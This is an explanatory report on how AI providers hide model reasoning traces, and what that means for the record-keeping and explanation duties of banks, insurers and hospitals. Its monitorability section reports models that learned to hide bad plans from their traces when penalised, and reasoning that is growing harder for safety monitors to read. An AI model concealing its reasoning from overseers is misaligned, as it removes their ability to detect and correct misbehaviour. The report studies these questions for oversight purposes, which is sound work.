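# Hidden AI reasoning and the records that banks, insurers and hospitals must keep

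## What is hidden, and what regulated firms must be able to show

Hidden AI reasoning is text that a language model writes on the way to an answer and that the company selling the model withholds from its customers. *Reasoning models* are language models trained to write out these intermediate steps. Banks, insurers and hospitals can use them for work on loan applications, claims and patient records. These organisations must explain their decisions to customers and patients, keep records, and satisfy their regulators. The largest US *model providers*, the companies that train the models and sell access to them, give customers either a shortened account of the intermediate steps or nothing readable. Whether this causes a problem for a bank or hospital depends on exactly what its duties require and on what the missing text would have added.

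### From question to answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes which tokens are likely to come next, picks one of them at random, and adds it to the text from which it computes the next token. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, explains that this random choice can lead to different answers to the same question.

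Reasoning models run the same procedure for longer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, compares the result to thinking out loud. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for the company's Claude models, the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons approaches that fail. It then draws on this text to write the answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the equivalent page for the GPT models, gives the length of this stage as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. In the sample usage record on that page, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer pays for all 1,186 but can read only 162.

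Suppose a bank gives such a model a loan application with payslips, bank statements and the bank's lending policy. The *reasoning trace*, also called the raw chain of thought, is the full text of the model's intermediate steps. It might run to several pages, in which the model adds up the applicant's monthly debts, counts a transfer from a relative as income, removes it two paragraphs later, and compares the total with the policy's limit. A *reasoning summary* is a shortened account of that text. At Anthropic, a different model writes it. The summary may leave out that the model first counted the transfer as income and then removed it. The *answer* is what the bank asked for, such as a recommendation to refuse the loan because debt payments would take 46% of income and the policy allows 40%.

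The summary and the answer can differ considerably even for simple questions. In OpenAI's sample output for a question about the capital of France, the summary covers the history and art of Paris and adding "a hint of that charm", but the answer is a single six-word sentence without it.

A *later justification* is any account of an answer produced after the answer itself. A loan officer may write it, a statistical tool may compute it, or an employee may ask the model why it recommended refusal. In the multi-step conversation that OpenAI uses as its illustration, the system carries questions and answers forward from one turn to the next but discards the reasoning. If an employee asks "why?" in such a conversation, the model writes a new explanation based on the application and its own earlier answer. That explanation may well be right, but it is not a record of the first run, and a firm that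 files it as one misdescribes its evidence.

OpenAI hid the raw chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1, from its release on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) said that users would see a model-written summary instead, and acknowledged that this decision had disadvantages. For part of 2025, Anthropic and Google did show raw reasoning. Anthropic made the thinking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet visible "in raw form" that February, as a research preview, according to *Claude's extended thinking* (2025). Google let developers read the traces of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* counted among that model's main advantages over OpenAI's models. Google soon replaced the traces with summaries, and Anthropic introduced summaries with Claude 4 in May 2025. Anthropic said then that only about 5% of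 thought processes were long enough to need summarizing, and that customers could ask its sales staff about access to the raw text. In 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers a setting that returns the trace. Customers get a summary, an empty field, or an *encrypted reasoning block*, a copy of the trace that only the provider can decrypt and that the customer sends back in later requests.

### A loan, a treatment, a diagnosis

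How much the trace matters depends on whether the model extracts facts from documents, drafts text for staff, recommends an outcome, or makes the decision.

When a bank refuses a loan, how much a language model's trace explains the refusal depends on what the model did. In Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans*, Gabe Nachand of the advisory firm Baker Tilly described mostly routine uses of AI as of July 2026: refreshing credit scores, updating the value of collateral and matching terms within loan documents. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reported more ambitious uses, with AI that scores borrowers and drafts loan memos, often at banks that have not updated their rules. If a model only reads payslips and passes an income figure to a conventional scoring formula, the reason for a refusal lies mostly in the formula. The trace would show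 little beyond how the model found the figure, although a misread payslip can be enough to cause a refusal. If the model itself assesses the file and recommends refusal, the trace is much closer to the reasons for the decision.

A health insurer that refuses to pay for treatment, such as a back operation, may have used a model to search the clinical notes for evidence that the patient tried physiotherapy first, to advise the nurse or doctor who reviewed the request, to write the refusal letter, or to turn the request down without a reviewer. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors calls transparency and explainability "especially important" for claims decisions and disputes about them, in guidance summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

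The hospital case looks different because nobody refuses anything. For example, a patient arrives short of breath, and a tool reads the record and blood results and suggests a clot in the lung. A doctor then decides whether to order a scan. The doctor is the first to need an explanation, within minutes and before deciding. The patient may want one much later, and so may a court if the suggestion was wrong.

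In all three settings, the distinction between recommending and deciding is unclear. An employee who approves several hundred recommendations a day decides very little. Where human involvement is meaningful, The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advises organisations to explain to the affected person how and why someone used an AI output to reach a judgement. No AI reasoning trace records the employee's part in that judgement.

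### Four duties and their readers

Laws on credit, insurance, medicine and personal data bundle their demands differently, but the demands fall into four kinds.

| Duty | What the firm produces | Who reads it | What that reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons to the person affected | A refusal letter or notice; in a hospital, the doctor's explanation | Applicant, policyholder, patient | The factors that settled this case, in plain words |
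| Answering a later request for explanation | A fuller account of one past decision | The same person, often with a lawyer or complaints body | Enough to contest the outcome, including the part staff played |
| Keeping logs and records | A dated file of inputs, outputs and actions | Auditors, investigators, courts, the next doctor | What happened, in what order, and who acted on it |
| Showing that the system was tested | Test results, validation reports, monitoring data | Supervisors and independent validators | How the system behaves over many cases, and where it fails |

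The reasons given with a decision have to be short and specific. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues repeat an example from the technical literature in which a bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because they earned £30,000 a year, and that it would have made an offer at £45,000. The applicant can check that reason, dispute it or act on it. The bank can find it by changing the income figure and running the system again, without a trace of the model's reasoning. If a language model makes the recommendation, the bank needs to run it several times because the output varies randomly. Thousands of tokens of intermediate steps would probably serve the applicant worse, since research in the same paper suggests that people can take in only about seven rules. Short reasons must still be clear, however. The US group Better Markets complained in November 2026 that a federal regulator's AI guidance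 for banks ignores the fair-lending risks of refusals without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

A later request for explanation requires more detail about a single case. The Alan Turing Institute distinguishes six types of explanation an affected person might receive: the rationale, who was responsible, what data the organisation used, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Only the rationale overlaps much with the contents of a trace. For the rest, a firm has to consult its own files and staff, usually in more than one department. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance the institute wrote with the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has separate parts for compliance teams, technical teams and senior management.

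Firms need logs because they often cannot reproduce a decision made with a model. The same input can produce a different output, because the output is partly random, and providers withdraw old models. OpenAI, for example, has already retired o1-preview and o1-mini from its API. An auditor who opens the file two years later therefore needs the documents the model received, its output, the model version and the name of the person who acted, all recorded at the time. The firm can also store an encrypted block of the model's reasoning, but neither the firm nor the auditor can read it.

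Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish *local* explanations, which identify the inputs behind one output and matter most to customers, from *global* ones, which describe how a model behaves overall and matter more to developers, validators and regulators. The supervisory guidelines they compared call for written documentation of a model's assumptions and limitations, validation by people who did not build it, and monitoring once it is in use. These requirements are hard to meet for models bought from other companies. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited in the paper, half of the respondents reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used because it came from third parties.

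Regulators disagree about what should follow from that. Japan's financial regulator concedes that firms may have to validate a third-party model using the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter and considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it. In the United States, federal banking agencies excluded agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) from their guidance in 2026, as Pape reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

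Testing is also where traces would be most useful, at least in bulk. VentureBeat reported that developers who lost access to Gemini's raw reasoning told Google they could no longer diagnose faults properly. A bank's testers could in principle read a thousand traces to look for one recurring mistake, such as counting overtime as regular pay. American Banker's *What Anthropic's latest Claude research means for banks* describes banks and regulators, too, as wanting to know how a model reached its output as well as what the output was.

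### Whether any duty reaches the trace

Some critics believe that firms cannot meet these duties if an AI's reasoning is hidden. In *The Encrypted Reasoning Problem*, the blogger briitoeknee argues that encryption makes it impossible to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output, and briitoeknee argues that nobody can explain a reasoning process they cannot access. This argument assumes that interpreting an output means reading the steps that came before it. 張 (2026), in *當思考鏈拒絕被閱讀 AI推理追蹤的審計危機與可控性焦慮*, a Chinese-language commentary on auditing AI, points out that the Act does not name the chain of thought as the method of explanation.

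In the developer forum thread *Massive Regression*, a Google employee responding to complaints could imagine raw thoughts becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems" in the long term, as models do more of their work in the reasoning stage. The employee was predicting what engineers will need to follow complicated systems, and did not address what records the law requires firms to keep.

A second difficulty with the critics' argument is that the trace may not contain the model's reasons. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues caution that the explanations reasoning models generate do not necessarily reflect how the models reached their conclusions. Newer systems may also write down less of their reasoning. Constantin reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that, according to safety researchers, OpenAI's Astra model reasons less in visible text. Even full access might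 therefore yield a less detailed record than it would have in 2025.

The practical question for a bank, an insurer or a hospital is whether the law requires the trace itself or only something that the firm can produce without it, from its own inputs, outputs, tests and staff. The answer may differ for each duty.

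## What model providers return in place of the reasoning

A bank's software reaches a model through the provider's application programming interface (API), a channel for sending requests and receiving structured replies. Suppose that in late 2026 the bank sends the loan file described above to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and gives each model a tool to look up the applicant's credit report. All three replies contain a readable answer, a readable record of every tool call, the model's name and a token count. The providers return the reasoning as a summary, encrypted text, or both.

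### One loan file, three replies

Claude's reply is a series of blocks, with one or more "thinking" blocks before the answer. Each thinking block has a text field and a signature, which contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. A display setting controls the text field, and Anthropic states that no value of this setting returns the raw reasoning. The value "summarized" returns a summary, while "omitted" leaves the field empty. Claude Opus 4.6 and older models return summaries by default. Newer models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, omit them, so a bank that relied on the default would stop receiving summaries when it upgraded to one of these models. Omitting the summary makes the answer start sooner but saves no money. Claude may skip the reasoning on simple requests, and the reply may then have no thinking block.

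Some Claude models also write short progress notes between tool calls for the person watching. For example, the model might write that it has checked the payslips and will look at the credit report next. When summaries are switched on, these notes arrive in the same kind of block as the reasoning summaries, and the bank's software cannot tell them apart.

OpenAI returns a reasoning item ahead of the answer. Its summary field stays empty unless the request asks for a summary, and for the newest models the customer may first have to verify its organisation with OpenAI. If OpenAI does not store the conversation, the item also includes an encrypted reasoning block by default. As recently as June 2026, customers had to request that block. The format also has a field for reasoning in clear text, but according to the developer forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False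 (stateless)*, it is meant for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Google's defaults are similar. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the new Gemini 4 Argon, customers receive only the final output unless they switch on "thought summaries". Each reasoning step has an encrypted signature, even when the model did very little reasoning. The summary beside it may be empty because the question was simple or the reasoning involved images. Google's second interface uses different field names but offers the same choice between a summary and nothing readable.

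OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens separately. In Google's sample reply to a short logic puzzle, the model used 297 tokens for reasoning and 171 for the answer. Anthropic includes reasoning in its billed total of output tokens, so the total is larger than the number of tokens in the visible text.

The tool calls are probably the most useful of these items to an auditor. The reply gives the name of the tool and the exact inputs, and the bank's own software runs the lookup and sends back the result, so the bank has both the request and the result. An auditor can tell from the log whether the model recommended refusal without requesting the credit report, but not how much weight the model gave to a report it did request.

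Providers return a model name, but some recent names no longer include a date. When a developer requested "gpt-5.2" from OpenAI in March 2026, the reply gave the version as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the default version as "gpt-6-astra", with no date. Anthropic's identifiers have also dropped the date, going from claude-opus-4-20250514 in mid-2025 to claude-opus-5-5 in its current examples. An undated name may well refer to a single fixed model, but an auditor comparing two files from different months cannot confirm that from the name.

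### Asking for the reasoning in the answer

Customers can try to obtain the hidden reasoning by asking the model to include it in its answer, but on six Claude models, including Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, this may end in a refusal labelled "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic advises customers to read the thinking blocks instead, which in practice means switching on summaries. After such a refusal, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the customer should change the prompt rather than retry it on another model.

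A bank can still ask the model for reasons, for example by having it list each lending rule the application fails and the line of the payslip that proves it. This should fall outside the restriction, because the bank is asking for facts about the application rather than a transcript of the model's intermediate steps. But Anthropic says only that extraction attempts "might be refused", so the bank would have to test its prompts on each model it uses.

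Current Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family can draw on their original reasoning when an employee later asks them to explain an answer. That reasoning stays available to the model by default, provided that the customer's software sends the encrypted blocks back or the provider stores the conversation. OpenAI's older design discarded the reasoning after each turn. Even with the newer models, the employee receives newly written text and cannot compare it with the original reasoning.

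### Missing and altered summaries

Developers have complained about missing summaries since at least July 2025. In the first post of *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported requesting detailed summaries from o3 and getting none more than 90% of the time. Another developer posted the identifier of a response with 12 empty summaries. OpenAI replied that the behaviour was "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when the request included tools. A developer who later asked about GPT-5.2 was told in the same thread to still expect occasional empty summaries. OpenAI suggested leaving tools out of the request, but a bank whose model needs them to look up credit reports would struggle to do that.

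Summaries can also stop arriving after they have worked for some time. The forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* reports that OpenAI's "concise" summaries began to come back empty on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini around 26 March 2026. They had worked for the developer who reported the fault for several weeks. A second forum member reproduced it and forwarded it to OpenAI. The "detailed" setting still worked but took one to two seconds longer. The affected replies had the status "completed" and no error message, so a firm that did not check the summary field would have kept storing empty summaries.

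The same developer's test question illustrates what a reader loses when the summary is empty. The question was how many times the letter h appears when the product of 674 × 324 is spelled out in English. In two runs, on 30 March and 1 April, the model used 302 and 253 reasoning tokens and answered four both times. The product is 218,376, so the correct answer is five; the model left out the h in "eighteen". Its answer lists the words it counted, so a careful reader can find the mistake without seeing the model's reasoning, but can't tell whether the model overlooked the word from the start or counted it and then dropped it when writing the answer.

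In July 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, began receiving empty placeholders instead of summaries, and after a repair they received only headings such as "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle". *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries* reports that the same model returned full paragraphs for the same puzzle through the paid API, also with the "detailed" setting. A summary's content can thus depend on which of a provider's products the customer uses.

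Google's customers have reported similar gaps. In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a developer using Gemini 3 Pro found that some requests had suddenly stopped returning summaries, although the summaries still arrived when the reply was streamed piece by piece. In *Batch Prediction*, a user of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite complained that replies to bulk jobs lacked even a count of reasoning tokens, although each reply had a signature.

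These complaints come from individual developers, and only the 90% figure indicates how often summaries fail. But they show that a summary can disappear or change even when the customer has done nothing.

When a provider does return a summary, software that the customer did not choose has written it. Anthropic does not show the second model's summary to the model that did the reasoning, so that model cannot correct errors in it. In June 2025 Anthropic warned that its summarisation was "subject to change". It has since changed the default to no summary and dropped the more detailed opening lines that older models returned. OpenAI introduced a new summary system for GPT-5 while o3 was still using the old one. The full GPT-5.2 reply that the developer posted in March names the model that answered but not the software that wrote summaries. A bank comparing summaries from different months could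 not tell whether the model's reasoning had changed or only the way the provider summarised it.

When Anthropic's safety systems flag part of the reasoning, the reply contains a separate "redacted" block with encrypted data instead of readable text, even if the customer has asked for summaries. A hospital that asks about dangerous drug doses might see such blocks more often than a lender.

### What an encrypted block can be used for

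An encrypted reasoning block lets the model continue earlier work. When the bank's software sends the block back, the provider decrypts it on its own servers and the model uses the reasoning to produce its next answer. Anthropic's API also uses the signature to verify that Claude generated the block. A stored block might therefore help show that a reply is genuine, but not what the model considered.

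Providers have tightened the conditions for sending blocks back, mainly to prevent *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that the instructions, tools and messages before a block are the same as when Claude produced it. If they differ, the API returns an error, unless the customer has chosen to have the block removed. The check applies to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four other models, including Opus 5.5. OpenAI has a similar rule from GPT-6.2 on, but its API removes the block and can report why. If a bank deleted an applicant's name from an old conversation for privacy and then tried to continue the conversation, it could lose the use of the reasoning at either company.

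On Fable 5.2 and three other recent models, blocks also work only for the account that created them or a linked account. If an outside auditor sent the bank's block from an unlinked account, Anthropic's API would drop the block and answer without returning an error. OpenAI also removes blocks that come from another organisation.

Only certain models can use a given block. No model other than Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can use blocks from either of them. OpenAI allows reuse only within the same model family, by a model at least as capable as the original. A bank that stored these blocks for several years would therefore depend on the provider to keep a compatible model in service. Google handles compatibility between models itself, but asks customers who manage their own conversation history to return all blocks unchanged. Google Cloud's enterprise platform returns an error if a required signature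 is missing.

### Why a second run does not recover the first

If the bank still has the original documents and prompt, it can send the request again. Because the model picks tokens at random, the bank will get new reasoning and perhaps a different answer. Developers used to reduce this variation with *sampling settings*. The best known, temperature, controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one.

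The newest models largely remove this control. Current Claude models reject requests with non-default sampling settings, and since the API version of 21 October 2026, Anthropic rejects requests to any model that include these settings, even at their default values. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove temperature and a related setting whenever the model reasons, and GPT-6 Astra cannot run with reasoning switched off. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default temperature and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results. Schmalbach reported in a blog post about Google's migration guide that some newer Gemini models accept the settings but ignore them. A bank that had set the temperature to zero for consistency might not notice that the setting had stopped working.

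OpenAI's instructions also rule out log probabilities when the model reasons. These give the likelihood the model assigned to each token it wrote. They might have shown whether "refuse" was nearly certain or only slightly more likely than "approve", at least at the moment the model wrote it.

Providers also retire models. None of the three models in Anthropic's June 2025 guide, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its readable reasoning, is on the company's November 2026 list. If an applicant questions a refusal two years later, the bank may no longer be able to run the model involved. While the model remains available, the bank can run it repeatedly on the same file to measure how often it recommends refusal, but these runs cannot show which considerations led to the refusal the applicant received.

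### Estimating the length of the hidden text

Customers pay for hidden reasoning tokens that only the provider counts. In *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) present PALACE, a system that estimates the number of hidden tokens from the prompt and the answer alone.

The researchers trained small language models, with one to three billion parameters, on questions, answers and the true length of the reasoning in between. They used traces from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it, because the text of those traces is public and anyone can count the tokens. After general training, each estimator received further training by trial and error in a particular subject, with a reward of

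R = max(0, 1 − |ŷ − y| / y),

where y is the true number of reasoning tokens and ŷ the estimate. An exact estimate earns 1, and an estimate that is off by 100% or more earns nothing. A separate component identifies the subject of each new question and selects the matching estimator.

The study counted an estimate as correct if it was within 33% of the true length. For a trace of 900 tokens, any estimate from about 600 to 1,200 was close enough. With one of the three-billion-parameter models, PALACE was correct for 87% of general questions, 62% of mathematics questions, 60% of coding questions and 59% of medical questions. A simpler tool that used only the lengths of the prompt and answer was correct for 45% of the medical questions.

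The medical result is weaker than it sounds. Wang and colleagues divided the medical traces into five groups of roughly equal size, and three of these groups lie between 500 and 1,200 tokens. If lengths are spread fairly evenly within each group, guessing 800 tokens every time would be correct for about half of the questions. PALACE also needs sample traces from the provider for training, which the companies in question do not release.

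Even a perfect estimate would give only the length of the reasoning. That could expose an inflated bill, and an unusually long trace might suggest that a case was difficult for the model. But a count of 900 tokens doesn't show whether the reasoning excluded the relative's transfer from the applicant's income or wrongly included it.

### What the bank has on file

| Item | Can the bank read it? | Is it stable? | Who controls it? |
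|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Yes | The saved copy is; a new run may differ | The bank writes the prompt and keeps the copy |
| Tool calls | Yes, including inputs | The saved copy is; a new run may call other tools | The bank, for tools that it runs itself |
| Reasoning summary | Yes, if one arrives | No; defaults, format and the summarising software change | The provider |
| Encrypted reasoning block | No | It works only with certain models and accounts, and often only with an unedited conversation | The bank has a copy; the provider has the key |
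| Reasoning token count | Yes, at OpenAI and Google, with occasional gaps | It varies from run to run | The provider |
| Model name | Yes | Newer names often have no date, and models leave service | The provider |

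## Why providers withhold the reasoning

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it attributed its decision to hide the model's traces to user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the traces for misbehaviour. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning mainly to prevent distillation, and also says the reasoning can contain private information. These reasons call for different degrees of secrecy, and a reason to keep traces off the open internet may not justify stopping a bank's auditor from reading a few hundred of them in a closed room.

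### Distillation

A developer who distils a model sends it many questions, collects the responses, and trains a second model, the student, to reproduce them. In the common form of this training, which Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) set out in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, the developer adjusts the student to make this sum as small as possible across all the responses:

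L = − Σₜ log P(rₜ | q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁),

where q is the question, rₜ is token number t of the response, and P is the probability that the student assigns to that token after reading the question and the tokens before it. The student learns something from every token. A one-word answer such as "refuse" teaches it very little. A trace of several pages gives it thousands of tokens to learn from, each an example of what a stronger model does next at that stage of the problem.

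Ma and colleagues call reasoning traces "rich supervision signals" that give a student model more than question-answer pairs do. But commercial models' answers usually include some explanation, so a competitor who collects only the answers still gets more than bare results.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies to collect such material. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

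| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision; later also Claude's traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

DeepSeek also asked Claude to explain its earlier answers step by step. Claude wrote these explanations after the fact, so they were justifications rather than traces of its original reasoning, but Anthropic considers them usable training data. MiniMax's campaign, which made up about four fifths of the traffic, targeted skills that any customer can observe in Claude's ordinary output. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders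 cannot check this evidence. According to the online journal Just Security, OpenAI and Google disclosed similar attempts on their own models in the same month.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and called distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy. They listed extracting reasoning among the advanced tactics. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that companies extract reasoning traces because they teach a student model methods as well as facts.

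The advisory has weaknesses. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld points out that they presented no direct evidence of state direction. The agencies also list Claude Sonnet 4 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, before Anthropic released Claude 4 that May. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

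*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks with the US Commerce Department in July 2026. The officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is legal, and Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use on their own models. The dispute is over using it on a competitor's model, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict. An anonymous US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two anonymous people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reasoning traces can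 be worth protecting even if distillation explains only a small part of China's progress.

It is less clear how well secrecy protects them. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1 with its reasoning hidden, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of the model's answers, translating them, and assembling 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic has acknowledged that encryption has not always kept traces secret either. Hiding the traces makes distillation harder and probably less effective, but does not stop it.

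Providers can reword a trace instead of hiding all of it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes rewording traces so that they keep their information for human readers but work less well as training material. The researchers tested this by training "student" models of up to 32 billion parameters on the reworded traces. Ma and colleagues have another language model rewrite the traces, and report that this lowered students' accuracy by up to 61.3% while the original model's answers stayed as accurate as before or improved. A reworded trace might well help a developer find a fault, but it is poor evidence for an auditor, who cannot tell what the rewriting changed. Traces rewritten by Ma and colleagues' method are especially poor evidence, because the method deliberately makes the reasoning worse as teaching material while leaving the final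 answer correct.

Measures against distillation can also affect ordinary customers. The three agencies advised AI companies to "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers. According to SecureWorld, this could mean shallower reasoning or a different style, and the company would not tell the account holder. To detect distillation, Anthropic looks for large volumes of requests that have a highly repetitive structure and cover a few narrow areas. A bank that sends 20,000 loan files a month with identical instructions fits this pattern fairly well, although it does not use fraudulent accounts. Anthropic intends its countermeasures not to make Claude worse for legitimate customers, but SecureWorld warns that such methods can misjudge who is a distiller. If a provider mistook a bank for a distiller, the bank's earlier test results would describe a better system than the one it was now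 using.

### Monitoring the traces

OpenAI's safety argument for hiding traces depends on *monitorability*, or how well a reader of a model's traces can detect or predict its misbehaviour. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it might want to check traces for signs that a model was manipulating a user. Such checks work only if the model writes freely, so the company cannot train it to keep its traces polite or in line with company policy. The traces may therefore contain text that OpenAI would not allow in an answer and did not want users to see.

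If developers train a model's reasoning traces to look acceptable, the model may learn to leave out a bad plan and still carry it out. In a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, a model penalised for bad thoughts learned to hide them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) cite this work in *Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety*, a position paper whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.

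The position paper gives two reasons why traces can reveal misbehaviour. On hard tasks, a model of the usual design has to write down intermediate results, because it has no other working memory for a long series of steps. On easier tasks, it may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, and training could change that tendency more easily. Korbak and colleagues warn that even indirect pressure might change it. For example, if the people who rate a model's answers can also see its traces, their preferences may affect how the model learns to reason.

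OpenAI's argument has a gap, because showing a trace to a customer does not train the model. The harm arises if the company responds to complaints or bad publicity by training the model to write more presentable traces. Korbak and colleagues considered this risk real. They saw a benefit in letting users notice and report problems, but feared that legal and reputational risks would push developers to make the traces "look safe". Their paper does not recommend for or against visible traces, even though OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is a co-author.

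Hiding traces also does not guarantee that training won't shape them. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses how OpenAI mistakenly let some graders see the traces during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which automatic graders score a model's attempts and the model learns to produce whatever scores well. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the traces in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

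OpenAI investigated and concluded that the damage was unlikely to be substantial. Redwood's reviewer, who had seen an early draft, mostly agreed and estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had caused. But the reviewer wrote that the evidence would not convince anyone who suspected OpenAI of selective reporting. The tests could have missed a rare but important change, such as the model no longer mentioning harmful goals in the few cases where it once had. To judge how likely that was, the reviewer needed to know the scale of the training, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive.

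Later results support the view that monitorability is fragile, though the decline seems to have several causes. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. Some changed a model's circumstances and tested whether a monitor could tell from the trace why the model's behaviour had changed. Others tested whether the monitor could identify which steps the model had used to solve a problem, or predict whether it had cheated. Monitors that read the traces did far better in almost every setting than those that saw only actions and outputs. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale of the time had not clearly reduced monitorability.

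In March 2026 OpenAI still found its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor. Its Astra model then did worse than earlier models on the company's standard evaluations. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, in which OpenAI attributes the worse results to traces that contain less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. Constantin noted that the 2025 position paper had recommended that developers report such changes.

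In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more intelligent. It found that models can do more reasoning without writing it down if they predict text better before further training or have certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over what its traces contain. The paper calls its measures of both abilities imperfect. AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that the UK institute's own tests also suggest monitoring is getting harder. On 5 December, draganover (2026) wrote in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move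 beyond monitoring traces.

If the trend continues, hiding traces will protect a less and less useful safety tool. A bank would also gain less from reading them.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a more hopeful result that complicates OpenAI's 2024 argument. Models trained directly to write traces that help a monitor predict their behaviour became easier to monitor, even when their monitorability had already declined. The researchers do not yet know how well this improvement survives further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. If it does survive, providers could train traces, as long as they reward them for being informative and not for looking good.

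### Harmful text, private data and speed

The simplest objection to showing traces is that nobody has checked them. Hospital staff might ask a model how to treat an overdose, and the model might work through lethal doses that it leaves out of the answer. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, a developer's commentary from the time of the launch, lists this concern under "safety and policy compliance". It is a sensible reason not to show traces to the general public, but it applies much less to a hospital pharmacist or an auditor, whose work already involves such information.

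Anthropic's privacy argument concerns conversations that leak or that someone shares. Encryption prevents people who obtain a copy from reading the reasoning, and on some models the restriction to linked accounts adds protection. But most of the private information in a bank's loan trace comes from the file the bank sent, so hiding it from the bank protects the applicant very little. The bank would still have to guard a readable trace as carefully as the rest of the file.

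Leaving out the summary lets Claude's answer start sooner. Speed is a weak reason to withhold the trace, though, because the model has to write it anyway and the provider could deliver it after the answer.

The competitive advantage of withholding reasoning is mostly protection from distillation, but competition can also push companies towards openness. DeepSeek showed R1's full reasoning traces to all users. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, describes this as a hugely popular feature that pressured Western companies to do the same.

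### What customers lose

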